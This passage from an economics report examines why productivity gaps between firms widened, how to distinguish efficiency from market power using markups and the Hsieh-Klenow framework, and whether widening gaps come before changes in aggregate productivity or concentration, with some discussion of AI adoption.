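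These results look inconsistent with those of Andrews and colleagues, who found that gaps widened partly because productivity grew quickly at the frontier. Much of the difference probably comes from which firms each study compared. A firm at the 90th percentile of its national industry is productive, but usually far less so than the top 5% worldwide. If a few dozen companies worldwide pull ahead of all the others, the national 90-50 gap hardly changes. The OECD's Orbis sample also leaves out small firms, so it misses many of the least productive businesses in national records.

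The gap at the bottom can widen because middling firms improve while weak ones stand still, or because weak firms that would once have closed survive and pull the 10th percentile down. Neither concentrates power. Because the 90-10 gap combines changes at the top and the bottom, it would have given a false warning in the early 2000s in countries where the leaders had not pulled away.

### Slower diffusion

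The most widely discussed explanation is that laggards now learn more slowly from leaders. Akcigit and Ates (2021), in *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory*, set out how this could change a whole economy. Their model works roughly as follows:

1. Each industry has a leader and a follower, and both can spend money on innovation. When they are level, both spend heavily, because one good idea puts either of them ahead.
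2. A follower can also catch up by learning what the leader already knows.
3. If this learning slows, followers stay behind for longer, and more industries end up with a dominant leader. Akcigit and Ates call this the composition effect.
4. Followers who are far behind give up on innovation, and leaders who no longer fear being overtaken relax too. This is the incentive effect. Entrants are also discouraged, because they have further to climb.

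Leaders may cause some of the slowdown deliberately. A summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes large firms buying promising patents and leaving the technology unused to keep smaller rivals from using it to grow.

Akcigit and Ates (2023), in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, fitted a model of this kind to the American economy and compared several possible causes of rising concentration and falling entry. Slower diffusion explained more than any other cause.

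The most direct evidence comes from Andrews and colleagues, who estimated how quickly firms close the distance to the frontier:

growth in a firm's TFP = δ × (its gap to the frontier last year) + γ × (growth of the frontier) + controls

A higher δ means laggards catch up faster. Between the late 1990s and 2010–2014, δ fell by almost 30%, with most of the fall before 2007. If δ starts at 0.20 and the frontier stands still, a laggard closes a fifth of its gap each year and half of it in about three years. If δ then falls by 30%, to 0.14, closing half the gap takes about four and a half years.

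Part of the estimated δ reflects rebounds, because a firm that has one bad year, or reports its sales wrongly, usually recovers the next year and looks as though it has caught up. If company accounts became more accurate, δ would fall with no change in diffusion. Akcigit and Ates infer diffusion in their model from the behaviour of the rest of the economy, rather than observing it.

Lashkari and Pearce found that research and development (R&D) per worker rose in every group of American manufacturers between 1987 and 2022, though it should have weakened if followers were discouraged and leaders complacent. But R&D became less effective. When they added the years after 2006 to their estimates, its effect on an industry's later productivity was a third to a half smaller. They think ideas have become harder to find, which would slow every firm at once and need not open any gap. They do not treat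 this as a refutation of Akcigit and Ates, whose model also has leaders slowing down, and they acknowledge a 2025 study that found no decline in the returns to research. But their results count against the simpler account in which big leaders surge ahead and only the followers stall.

### Software and other intangible capital

Intangible capital is anything a firm invests in that has no physical form, such as software, data, designs, brands and staff training. Software is expensive to write but almost free to copy, which favours large firms. If a delivery-planning system costs £1 million a year to maintain and saves £1 an order, a firm with ten million orders a year gains £9 million, while a firm with fewer than a million would lose money by using it.

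Maarten De Ridder's *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (2024) models the effect of intangibles on the whole economy. Intangibles raise a firm's fixed costs and lower the cost of each extra sale. In the model, firms that use them well can undercut their rivals, which deters new entrants. Productivity growth rises at first, then slows because fewer rivals try to innovate. The economist James Bessen has linked the growing dominance of large firms to proprietary software, which firms write for their own use.

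Industry patterns fit the theory fairly well. In computer and information services, Andrews and colleagues found that the top 2% of firms pulled away from the rest of the top 5% by 3.4% a year in labour productivity, but they saw no such split in other services. In data services such as hosting and web portals, the gap between frontier and laggards widened by about 3 percentage points a year more than in services generally. The OECD's *A reflection on the past 10 years, and future priorities* reports that the leading business groups also gained more market share in industries that use intangibles heavily. The 2024 OECD report also cites work by Carol Corrado and coauthors in which intangibles play a key role in widening the gap.

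The main objection is that some of the divergence may be unrecorded investment by frontier firms. Company balance sheets include some software, data and R&D, but leave out most spending on brands, training and reorganisation, and any missing input shows up in TFP as efficiency. Frontier firms really do produce more per worker, but a rival with enough money could close this part of the gap by making the same investments.

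High fixed costs also don't easily explain why productivity gaps in national records widened mainly at the bottom, including in manufacturing. A firm at the 10th percentile was unlikely to buy the delivery system in any decade. It may fall behind the median if mid-ranked firms have started using cheap software and it has not, but that gap would come more from the software's failure to spread than from the firm's small size.

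### Firms that respond less to their own productivity

Gaps also depend on how readily firms expand or shrink when their efficiency changes. Normally a bakery that becomes more efficient hires staff and bakes more. It has to cut prices to sell the extra loaves and its ovens fill up, so its sales per worker fall back towards the average. Its inefficient rival loses staff and customers, and eventually closes. If firms expand and shrink less readily, this levelling weakens and gaps in labour productivity stay wider, even when the underlying differences in efficiency have not changed.

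In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020), Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda tested two possible reasons why American workers had been moving between businesses less and less. Businesses might be facing smaller swings in productivity, or they might be adjusting employment less in response to the same swings. Decker and his coauthors found that the swings had grown larger, while employment responded less to them.

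Across 16 other countries, entry rates, job reallocation and young firms' share of employment all fell between 2005 and 2018, according to the 2024 OECD report. Business registrations surged in 2021, but the surge had faded by 2023. Andrews and colleagues found that more firms over ten years old were surviving despite losing money for at least two years in a row, and that the average productivity of these firms fell. This would widen the productivity gap by lowering the bottom of the distribution, even without any change at the top.

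It is less clear that friction, such as higher costs of hiring or firing, caused the weaker responses. They may be partly a result of market power, because an efficient firm with loyal customers can keep its prices unchanged and take the savings as profit instead of expanding. The OECD report includes evidence for this. Across 12 countries, firms whose productivity grew by 10% more than their competitors' in one year added about 1.35% more jobs over the next five. The link was only about half as strong where markups differed greatly between firms, a pattern that suggests less competition.

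This explanation is also incomplete, because slow reactions can preserve a gap but not create one. Decker and his coauthors found that the shocks themselves had become more dispersed, and something else must account for that.

### Protected markets

Firms under little competitive pressure have less reason to adopt better methods. Andrews and colleagues tested whether weak regulatory reform had allowed laggards to fall behind, using an OECD index that scores regulations from 0 (open to competition) to 6 (restrictive). Their data covered ten service industries, including telecommunications, electricity, retail and legal services, in 14 countries between 1998 and 2013. They compared five-year changes in the score with five-year changes in the productivity gap between each country's laggards and the global frontier.

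The gap grew more where reform was slower. In legal and accounting services, for example, it widened by 3.8% a year. Andrews and colleagues estimate that it would have widened by only about 2.1% if these professions had opened up as fast as telecommunications did. Slow reform accounted for about 40% of the widening across the industries they simulated.

The direction of cause is uncertain, because inefficient firms may lobby for protection and a struggling industry may prompt governments to reform it. To address this, Andrews and colleagues predicted each reform from how strict the industry's rules had been at the start and how much other countries had reformed, neither of which the industry's recent performance should affect. The estimated effect became larger but less precise. The first predictor is questionable, because industries with strict rules may have developed differently even without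 reform.

Regulation loosened almost everywhere over the period, so it cannot on its own explain why gaps started to widen. The evidence fits better if some other force was pushing firms apart and competition limited the divergence where governments allowed it. Andrews and colleagues similarly attribute the divergence to structural change and say weak policy made it worse. Their regulation results cover only services and exclude the United States.

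### The signature each cause should leave

These explanations overlap, since slow diffusion may result from expensive software or protected markets. But they make different predictions about which firms move, stay on top and invest. The table shows what to expect if each cause acted alone. Its last row adds the view that ideas are getting harder to find, which could slow productivity growth without opening a gap.

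| Cause | End of the distribution that moves | Turnover among leaders | Entry of new firms | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower diffusion | Top pulls away from middle and bottom | Falls | Falls | Followers cut R&D, then leaders ease off |
| High fixed costs of intangibles | Extreme top, mostly in software-heavy industries | Falls after an early reshuffle | Falls | Leaders spend more on software and data; others do not |
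| Weaker response to productivity | Both ends, in labour productivity more than in TFP | Falls among the largest firms | New firms appear but grow slowly | Efficient firms hire and invest less than before |
| Weak pro-competition reform | Middle and bottom fall behind, in protected industries only | Falls in those industries | Falls in those industries | Laggards adopt less new technology |
| Ideas harder to find | Neither | No clear change | No clear change | R&D rises while growth falls |

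No single cause in the table fits the whole record before generative AI. The gap at the extreme top widened most in computer and data services, which points to intangibles. The gap at the bottom widened in most national records, which points to weak firms surviving and to protected markets. Entry of new firms and turnover among leading firms both fell, which is consistent with three of the causes. R&D rose across American manufacturing, which counts against slower diffusion as the whole explanation. Most plausibly, at least two processes were under way at once, and only the one at the top resembles the concentration of power that the indicator is meant to detect.

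Very low interest rates may also have contributed. The economists Ernest Liu, Atif Mian and Amir Sufi have argued that such rates give industry leaders more reason than followers to invest. This would widen the gap between top firms and the rest and raise leaders' investment, much as intangibles do. To tell the two causes apart, an analyst would need to check whether the gap narrows when rates rise.

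AI could most plausibly widen the gaps between firms by strengthening the effect of intangibles. A firm that trains a model on its own records, or rebuilds its operations around one, pays a large fixed cost and then spreads it over every sale. The 2024 OECD report found that larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt AI and tended to have the digital infrastructure and skills it requires. The OECD's *Foundations for Growth and Competitiveness 2026* (2026) warns that without wider investment in skills and infrastructure, the largest firms may keep most of the benefit. The effect should be weakest for tools that firms rent by the month, because renting turns a fixed cost into a running cost that a small firm can afford.

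AI could also strengthen the position of established firms in protected markets without any change in the law. If only licensed lawyers may give legal advice, a start-up cannot offer AI legal advice directly to customers, while established law firms can use the same system to cut their costs.

AI will make it harder to tell how firms respond to their own productivity. A firm that uses AI to raise output may increase its sales without hiring anyone, so it would seem to have stopped responding if its growth were measured by jobs. Analysts should therefore check whether sales, as well as employment, still move towards more productive firms.

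Of the causes of the widening gaps, the slow spread of know-how between firms is the one AI could most plausibly reverse. Much of what separates a good firm from a poor one is unwritten knowledge, such as how to plan a shift or price a contract. An AI assistant can give a small firm some of that knowledge without an expensive hire. But the firms that adopted the most new digital tools during the pandemic were already larger, more productive and more digital. If AI spreads in the same way, it will widen the gap first and narrow it only when the slower adopters catch up.

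AI may also make research more productive, and Lashkari and Pearce mention its potential to revitalise the frontier. The most productive firms would then improve and the gap would widen, just as it would if a few firms were entrenching themselves. Turnover and entry are the best way to tell the two apart. If AI is making good ideas easier for everyone to develop, new firms should keep appearing and the leading firms should keep changing.

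## Telling higher productivity from market power

Nearly all the gaps in the previous two sections come from sales figures, so they mix a firm's efficiency with its prices. In logs, with everything measured against the industry average:

change in revenue productivity = change in physical productivity + change in the firm's own price

For example, if a laundry's sales per worker rise 20% more than its rivals' but its prices also rise 15% more, the linen washed per worker rises only about 4% more. *The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026) similarly attributes AI developers' very high revenue per employee largely to pricing power.

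Customers gain from a laundry that washes more linen, and rivals may learn to copy it. A laundry that charges more already has some power over its customers, so a productivity gap that comes from its prices appears too late to be an early warning.

### When every firm looks equally productive

Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, worked out how sales-based productivity gaps would behave if nothing hindered competition. In their model, each firm sells its own variety of a product, and customers switch between varieties when prices change. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily they switch, so a firm that cuts its price by 1% sells about s% more. Every firm pays the same for labour and capital and can grow without raising its unit costs. The most profitable price is s/(s − 1) times marginal cost, so with s = 4 every firm has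 a markup of 1.33.

Suppose one laundry in this world is twice as efficient as another:

1. Its cost per tonne is half as high.
2. Its markup is the same, so its price is half as high too.
3. From the same inputs it washes twice as much linen and sells each tonne for half as much, so its sales per unit of input are the same.
4. At half the price it sells 2^4 = 16 times as much linen, which gives it 8 times the sales.

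One laundry has twice the physical productivity of the other, but their revenue productivity is the same. The more efficient laundry is much bigger. In this model, a gap in revenue productivity appears only when something prevents this adjustment in size or lets a firm charge more. The table adds one laundry that cannot adjust its size and one that can charge more.

| Laundry | Tonnes per £30,000 of inputs | Cost per tonne | Price per tonne | Sales per £30,000 of inputs |
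|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | £1,000 | £1,333 | £40,000 |
| Efficient, fully expanded | 60 | £500 | £667 | £40,000 |
| Efficient, not yet expanded | 60 | £500 | £1,121 | £67,300 |
| Ordinary, next to a hospital with no other supplier | 30 | £1,000 | £1,600 | £48,000 |

The laundry in the third row has just doubled its efficiency but still has the staff and machines of an ordinary laundry. It can sell twice as much linen by cutting its price 16%, so its sales per unit of input are 68% above the ordinary level. They fall back to £40,000 once it expands. Expansion is delayed by adjustment costs, meaning the expense and delay of hiring, building and finding customers.

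This partly supports the proposed indicator, because the revenue gap opens before the efficient laundry takes over the market. But the gap closes as the laundry becomes dominant, and the hospital's supplier also has an above-average figure without being efficient.

Hsieh and Klenow treat the obstacles as taxes. In their formula, revenue productivity is proportional to (1 + t_K)^a / (1 − t_Y), where t_Y is anything that works like a tax on output, t_K is anything that makes capital more expensive relative to labour, and a is capital's weight in production. A legal limit on firm size that works like a 20% tax on output therefore raises a firm's measured revenue productivity by 25%, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. They usually interpret high revenue productivity as a sign that something is holding a firm back, but acknowledge that a protected monopolist "happily restricting" its output would also have high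 revenue productivity.

Their American data, from manufacturing censuses between 1977 and 1997, fit adjustment costs better than monopoly. Revenue productivity was higher in growing plants than in shrinking ones and declined as plants got older. If anything, it was lower in larger plants, which is evidence against the biggest American factories of that period charging the highest markups. In India it rose strongly with size, and in China it mostly rose too.

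The benchmark does not hold exactly anywhere. Klenow (2022), in a set of lecture slides, lists as a basic fact that plants with higher physical productivity also have much higher revenue productivity, and that much of the spread in revenue productivity is persistent. So revenue productivity carries some information about efficiency. But part of this correlation comes from the method. The censuses that Hsieh and Klenow used record sales rather than quantities, so they estimated quantities by raising each plant's sales to the power s/(s − 1), with s = 3. A plant with eight times the sales and eight times the inputs of another has the same revenue productivity, but this method makes its physical productivity 2.8 times as high. With s = 10, the top of the range of estimates they cite, it would be 1.3 times as high.

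Hsieh and Klenow explain that their measure of physical productivity also includes quality, variety and customers' tastes, so a popular brand counts as efficiency. Among US plants in 1997, the standard deviation of log physical productivity was 0.84, compared with 0.49 for revenue productivity. The 0.84 is best read as a measure of how much more some plants can sell, for whatever reason.

### Plants that report quantities

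Hsieh and Klenow took their distinction between physical and revenue productivity from Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson, who published a study in 2008 of a few industries whose products are simple enough to count. The study used American plants that made things like concrete, bread, petrol and ice and reported quantities as well as sales.

More efficient plants charged lower prices, as the benchmark predicts. But they passed on only part of their cost advantage, so revenue productivity still differed between plants, though somewhat less than physical productivity did. Plants with high revenue productivity tended to charge higher prices. New plants charged less than established ones, so their sales understated their efficiency. An analyst with only sales figures would therefore have ranked some efficient newcomers too low and some high-priced incumbents too high, an error that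 makes an industry look more entrenched than it is.

Hsieh and Klenow note that the spread in this study had a standard deviation of around 0.22, about a quarter of their estimate for American manufacturing. One reason is that concrete varies little, whereas their figures cover every industry and include differences in quality.

Differences in quality also limit what an analyst can learn from counting units of output. The economist Orr studied machinery makers in India between 2000 and 2007 and found that quality and physical productivity were negatively correlated. Better machines take more labour and materials to make, so a firm that moves upmarket produces fewer of them per worker and would seem to be falling behind if judged by quantity alone.

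### From productivity gaps to market shares

In the benchmark, a firm's sales are proportional to its physical productivity, A, raised to the power s − 1. This allows an analyst to calculate how much concentration a given gap should produce once every firm has fully adjusted. Write k for s − 1. Then:

1. Firm i's market share is A_i^k divided by the sum of A^k over all N firms.
2. The HHI adds up the squared shares, so it equals the sum of A^(2k) divided by the square of the sum of A^k.
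3. If log productivity is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation d, the average of A^k is exp(km + k²d²/2). The average of A^(2k) is exp(2km + 2k²d²).
4. With many firms, the numerator is therefore about N × exp(2km + 2k²d²), and the denominator is about N² × exp(2km + k²d²).

Dividing one by the other leaves:

HHI ≈ exp((s − 1)² × d²) / N

If all firms are equally productive, d is zero and the HHI is 1/N, its lowest possible value. The table shows the HHI for three cases with 100 firms, on a scale from 0 to 1 and, in brackets, on the 10,000-point scale of the laundry example.

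| | s | d | 90-10 ratio, physical productivity | Markup of every firm | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 0.35 | 2.5 | 1.33 | 0.030 (301) |
| Wider productivity gap | 4 | 0.45 | 3.2 | 1.33 | 0.062 (619) |
| Customers switch more easily | 5 | 0.35 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.071 (710) |

In the second row, a moderate widening of the productivity gap doubles concentration. The productivity lead becomes market share, which is the second step in the argument that the indicator works as hoped.

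In the third row, concentration more than doubles although no firm's productivity has changed, so an analyst watching the productivity gap would miss the increase. Customers have become quicker to switch, perhaps because they can compare prices online or because national chains have reached their town, and they have moved to the firms that were already cheapest. The industry is more concentrated because competition is tougher, and every firm's markup has fallen.

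The formula is only a guide. It assumes all 100 firms have the same markup, which is unlikely if one becomes dominant. It also somewhat overstates the HHI when there are few firms and the productivity gap is wide, because its average includes very large firms so rare that a group of 100 often has none. Finally, it predicts the HHI at the end of an adjustment that may take many years.

The official American gaps are not valid inputs to this formula, because d stands for physical productivity and the official gaps are based on sales. For example, the Census Bureau series has an unweighted interquartile gap in TFP of 0.532 for 2021, which implies a standard deviation of 0.39 for a normal distribution. With s = 4 and 100 firms, the formula then gives a plausible but meaningless HHI of 0.041.

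The error can even reverse the conclusion, because a wider gap in revenue productivity could accompany less concentration. In the model, a firm's sales are proportional to (physical productivity ÷ revenue productivity)^(s − 1). If two firms are equally efficient and s = 4, the one with 10% higher revenue productivity charges 10% more and has 25% lower sales.

### Superstar firms and the labour share

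In their work on superstar firms, David Autor and his co-authors linked rising concentration to a falling labour share. The pattern they found in American census records from 1982 to 2012 resembles the third row. The typical firm's labour share changed little, and most of the overall fall came from customers moving to large firms whose labour shares were already low.

Their explanation uses a simple formula for one firm:

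labour share = (labour's output elasticity ÷ markup) + (overhead wages ÷ value added)

Labour's output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labour. Overhead wages go to staff the firm needs whatever its size, such as an accountant. Suppose the elasticity is 0.8. A small firm with a markup of 1.2 that spends 10% of its value added on overhead wages has a labour share of about 77%. A superstar firm with a markup of 1.4 that spends 1% of its value added on overhead wages has a labour share of about 58%. If superstars' share of the industry's value added rises from 50% to 80%, the industry's labour share falls from 67% to 62%, even though no firm has cut anyone's pay.

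Autor and his co-authors think the shift may have begun because customers became more sensitive to price, or because new technology favoured the best firms. Either could raise concentration without any firm trying to keep rivals out. But a firm that wins its market fairly can still become hard to dislodge later, so this explanation only partly reassures someone worried about power.

The OECD report on sustainable productivity growth found the same pattern in other countries. More productive firms had lower labour shares, and value added moved towards firms with persistently low labour shares.

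Émilien Gouin-Bonenfant has proposed a more direct link from productivity gaps to the labour share, which works through wages and does not depend on product prices. In his model, firms compete for workers, and a very productive firm only has to pay a little more than its rivals can afford, so the gap protects it from competition for staff. Suppose laundry A produces £50,000 of value per worker, and its rivals can pay at most £30,000. A offers £31,000, so its workers get 62% of the value they produce. If A's productivity rises to £60,000 and its rivals' productivity stays the same, A can keep paying £31,000, and the workers' share falls to 52%.

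Gouin-Bonenfant's mechanism is the best theoretical support for watching the gap, because in it a wider gap itself lowers the labour share. It is also a reason to watch the 90-50 gap more closely than the 90-10 gap. A highly productive firm's wages depend on the rivals that could hire its workers, and a struggling firm at the 10th percentile could not hire them.

### How economists estimate markups

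Another way to separate efficiency from market power is to estimate markups. Company accounts do not report marginal cost, so De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, inferred it from how firms use their inputs. If a firm keeps its costs as low as possible, then for any input that it can adjust freely:

markup = output elasticity of the input × (sales ÷ spending on the input)

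Suppose a firm has sales of £100, spends £70 on the input, and would produce 0.85% more if it used 1% more of the input. An extra 1% of the input costs £0.70 and produces goods worth £0.85 at the current price. The markup is 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21.

De Loecker and colleagues applied this to American listed companies, using as their input the "cost of goods sold", an accounting line for direct costs such as materials and production wages. They estimated that the average markup, weighted by sales, rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, and that the average profit rate rose from 1% to 8%. The median markup did not change. The average rose because the highest markups rose sharply and sales moved towards firms with high markups. If these estimates are right, a minority of firms gained a great deal of pricing power while the typical firm gained none, which is close to what the warning is meant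 to detect.

Critics object to the sample, the elasticities and the use of sales data. In a comment on the article, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) found that the code behind the result dropped 27% of the observations for reasons the article never stated. Most of the dropped firms had not reported selling and administrative expenses as a separate line, which American accounting rules allow. They included Ford, Delta Airlines and UPS, and on average they had lower markups than the firms that remained.

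With those firms added back, the average markup still reached a similar level by 2016, but almost all of the increase came from finance and insurance. That increase is largely an accounting effect, because the database counts a bank's interest income as sales but usually leaves its interest payments out of the cost of goods sold. For example, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had an estimated markup of 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average rose only from just below 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35.

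De Loecker and colleagues replied that outliers in the pharmaceutical industry explained the difference. Benkard and colleagues then dropped that industry and got nearly the same result, which seems a convincing answer.

They also found that existing firms' markups fell on average, while sales moved towards firms with higher markups. Suppose one firm has a markup of 1.10 and 80% of sales, and another has a markup of 1.60 and 20%. The sales-weighted average is 1.20. If both cut their markups by 0.05 but now sell equal amounts, the average rises to 1.30. The finding is closer to the superstar account than to one in which firms everywhere gained power over their customers.

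The elasticity is the part of the formula that nobody can observe. Suppose the firm in the earlier example automates some production, so that its direct costs fall from £70 to £60 while its spending on software and office staff rises by £10. If an analyst still uses an elasticity of 0.85, the markup seems to rise from 1.21 to 1.42. But if output now depends less on direct inputs, so that the elasticity has fallen to 0.73, the markup has hardly changed.

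Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle (2026), in *Rising Markups or Changing Technology?*, used a long series of data on individual factories and let output elasticities differ much more between factories in the same industry and over time than earlier researchers had. They found a much smaller rise in markups in American manufacturing, and possibly none. The differences between their estimates and the usual ones were related to computer investment per worker and to how much capital factories used, so changing technology is a likely explanation. De Loecker and Eeckhout, in their survey *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, maintain that output elasticities have not risen and that markups have gone up because sales have shifted between firms and spending on variable inputs has fallen relative to sales.

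AI will make it harder to tell higher productivity from market power. A firm that replaces call-centre staff with software will often move spending out of direct costs, and the usual formula will then give a higher markup even if the firm has gained no power over its customers.

Albrecht and Decker (2023) object, among other things, that the available data let economists estimate only how sales respond to inputs, not how output does. Productivity estimates have the same weakness. A firm with pricing power must cut its price to sell more, so its sales respond less than its output does, and in the simplest case the response is smaller by exactly the size of the markup. The markup estimate, which multiplies the sales elasticity by the ratio of sales to cost, then always equals 1, whatever the true markup. Economists who use sales data need further assumptions about prices to get any other estimate.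 The estimate by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal that markups explain less than a third of the widening gap in services depends on similar assumptions, so the true share could be quite different.

Studies of individual industries can avoid some of these difficulties because researchers know the products and often the prices. *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power* (Miller, 2024) reviews such studies covering long periods. It finds that technology played a large role in how those industries changed, and that the studies did not identify weak antitrust enforcement as a cause of greater market power.

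Baker and Scott Morton disagree with this interpretation. They argue that several kinds of evidence, each with different weaknesses, all suggest that market power in the US has been growing for decades, even if some of the rise in markups has other causes. Their argument is strongest if the weaknesses are in fact different, but several of the methods rely on the same company accounts.

The finding that has held up best in the dispute is that sales moved towards firms with high markups. The evidence that firms in general gained pricing power is much weaker. An analyst using the proposed warning should therefore track which firms are growing and what their markups are, and should not treat a rise in the average markup as proof that power is concentrating.

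### Checks an analyst can run

When a firm's revenue productivity rises relative to its industry's, an analyst can look for signs that the firm became more efficient and passed the gain on to customers, became more efficient and kept the gain, or only raised its prices.

| Check | More efficient, passes the gain on | More efficient, keeps the gain | Charges more, no more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
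| Price relative to rivals | Falls | Little change | Rises |
| Quantity per unit of input | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Quantity sold | Rises strongly | Rises little | Flat or falling |
| Profit as a share of sales | Little change after it has expanded | Rises | Rises |
| Lead over rivals | Lasts until rivals improve | Lasts while rivals cannot copy or undercut it | Lasts while customers cannot leave |

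**Prices** are the quickest check where the product is standard. Public tenders, online price lists and the price surveys behind official inflation figures show what a firm charges relative to its rivals. But market power can grow while the price stays the same. In the laundry example at the start, A kept its price at £1,000 a tonne after adopting AI, while its marginal cost fell from £580 to £500, so its markup rose from 1.72 to 2.0. A's efficiency and market power both increased, and an analyst would have needed to know its costs as well as its price to notice.

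Output quantities are available in more industries than official productivity statistics cover. Power companies report megawatt-hours, airlines report passenger-kilometres and insurers often know how many claims they have settled. Analysts should pair each count with a measure of quality, such as delays or complaints, because of the problem Orr found. Consulting, advertising and much other office work have no natural unit of output, and their prices are often secret. In those industries, which may be among the most exposed to AI, sales-based figures cannot distinguish higher productivity from market power.

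Profit rates help distinguish changes in technology from changes in pricing power, because they include every cost. The automating firm in the earlier example has sales of £100. At first it spends £70 on direct costs, £15 on overheads and £10 on capital, leaving a profit of £5. After automating, it spends £60 on direct costs and £25 on overheads, and its capital costs stay the same. Its estimated markup rises from 1.21 to 1.42 but its profit is still £5, so the extra margin is paying for software and office staff.

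A low profit rate is less informative than a high one. Firms record most spending on training and reorganisation as a cost in the year it occurs, so a firm that is building a lasting lead may look unprofitable for several years. Hsieh and Klenow found a related pattern in American factories, where physical productivity tended to grow faster in plants that had started with low revenue productivity. Multinationals can also move profits between countries, so an analyst should use accounts for the whole group.

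**Turnover among leaders** shows whether a lead is lasting. An analyst can list an industry's most productive and largest firms each year, count how many are still on the lists five years later, and compare the result with the industry's past. The analyst should also record each firm's growth. In the table of laundries, the efficient laundry had temporarily high sales per unit of input because it had too little capacity. If a firm still has a large lead in revenue productivity long after it has stopped expanding, adjustment costs no longer explain it. Persistent reporting errors still could, so the analyst should first apply the test from *Misallocation or Mismeasurement* and compare growth in the firm's sales with growth in its inputs. If the test doesn't point to reporting errors and the firm's prices have not fallen, market power is the most likely explanation.

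## Whether widening gaps come before changes in aggregate statistics

The productivity gap can work as an early warning only if it widens before national productivity, concentration or the labour share moves. The main studies of timing look only at national productivity. They find that gaps often widen a few years before productivity growth picks up, although the pattern is unreliable. They do not test whether gaps widen before a few firms take over a market.

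### New firms, then a wider gap, then faster growth

The best-known test, by Foster and colleagues, builds on an idea that the economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper published in 1982. A new technology draws many new firms into an industry. They try different ways of using it, and some do much better than others, so the gap between firms widens. Eventually the unsuccessful firms close and the successful ones grow, which economists call a shakeout. Productivity growth then speeds up and the gap narrows.

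Foster and colleagues did not measure innovation directly, so they used the rate at which new firms appeared as a stand-in. Their test worked as follows:

1. They took a Census Bureau register that covers almost every private American employer outside farming, about 6 million firms a year. They added sales figures for 1996–2013, which were available for more than 80% of firms, and reweighted those firms to represent the rest.
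2. They calculated each firm's sales per worker, adjusted for industry prices, and then the interquartile gap in each four-digit industry.
3. They averaged the figures over three-year periods, beginning with 1997–1999, to smooth out booms and recessions.
4. They estimated how the gap in one period depended on entry in the two periods before it:

gap = a × (entry rate one period ago) + b × (entry rate two periods ago) + industry effect + period effect

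The industry effect removes permanent differences between industries, and the period effect removes anything that affected all industries at once. Foster and colleagues then ran the same regression with productivity growth in place of the gap. They estimated a and b separately for high-tech industries, which employ many scientists and engineers, and for all others. The table shows how the gap and productivity growth later differed when an industry's entry rate was one percentage point higher.

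| | One period later | Two periods later |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile gap, high-tech | +0.009 | −0.008* |
| Interquartile gap, other industries | +0.006 | −0.001* |
| Annual productivity growth, high-tech | −0.5 points* | +1.1 points |
| Annual productivity growth, other industries | −0.8 points | +0.9 points |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The productivity gap widens in the first period while growth slows or stalls, and growth speeds up in the second. The wider gap comes about three years before the faster growth, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. The estimates are larger for high-tech industries, as the theory predicts, but the difference from other industries is within the margin of error.

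The effect on the gap is also small. Even if an industry's entry rate rose by five percentage points, its gap would widen by less than 0.05. By comparison, the official gap in output per hour among factories fell by 0.14 in 2019, when the Census Bureau drew a new sample.

A bigger problem for the proposed warning is that these regressions use entry as the predictor. They show that a burst of start-ups tends to precede a wider gap and then faster growth, but not that a wider gap predicts growth without such a burst. Foster and colleagues also compared the gap and productivity growth year by year in high-tech industries, and found that past growth helped to predict the gap. A jump in growth briefly narrowed the gap.

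The sequence broke down after 2000. In the 1990s, firm entry, the productivity gap and productivity growth all rose in high-tech industries. After 2000, entry and productivity growth fell, but the gap widened even faster. Gort and Klepper's account implies that it should have narrowed. Foster and colleagues suspect that the gap widened because efficient firms faced growing obstacles to expansion. An analyst watching only the gap would have seen it widen in both the boom and the slump, but could have distinguished the two by also watching the entry rate.

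Foster and colleagues also found that a large part of high-tech productivity growth in the late 1990s came from a closer match between firms' productivity and their share of employment, with more productive firms employing more of the workers. This contribution shrank after 2000. The productivity gap was widening fastest while a productivity lead was doing less to make firms bigger, which counts against the idea that a productivity lead turns into market share.

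### The same test on factories

In *Chaos Before Order* (2021), Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues repeated the exercise with official data on gaps in total factor productivity (TFP) for 86 manufacturing industries, using two-year periods from 1997 to 2017. They classed 16 of the industries as high-tech.

In those 16 industries, when the entry rate of new factories was one percentage point higher, the TFP gap grew 2.9 points a year faster over the next two years and TFP growth was 0.7 points slower. Two years later, the gap grew 4.6 points a year more slowly and TFP growth was 0.6 points faster, though the difference in TFP growth was not statistically significant. In the other 70 industries, entry had little relationship with the TFP gap.

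The initial widening also depended on how entry and productivity were measured. It was no longer statistically significant when Cunningham and colleagues counted new firms instead of new factories. When they used output per hour instead of TFP, the high-tech gap widened clearly only in the third period after entry, when growth was also picking up, so the widening did not come before faster growth.

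Individual industries fit the pattern even less well. In semiconductors, the gap widened most in 2001–2003, but TFP had grown fastest in 1997–1999. Among computer makers, changes in the gap had no obvious connection with entry. Cunningham and colleagues call their results suggestive. The results describe an average tendency in high-tech manufacturing, and an analyst could not rely on them to forecast a particular industry.

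### Gaps that widened as monopolies ended

Brown, Dinlersoz and Earle (2016), in *Does Higher Productivity Dispersion Imply Greater Misallocation?*, studied what happened to productivity gaps between firms when governments opened markets to competition. In their model, more people start firms when doing so becomes cheaper. Nobody knows in advance how productive a new firm will be, so more new firms means more very productive and very unproductive ones, which widens the gap. Tougher competition also closes some of the least productive firms, which narrows the gap, so overall it can widen or narrow.

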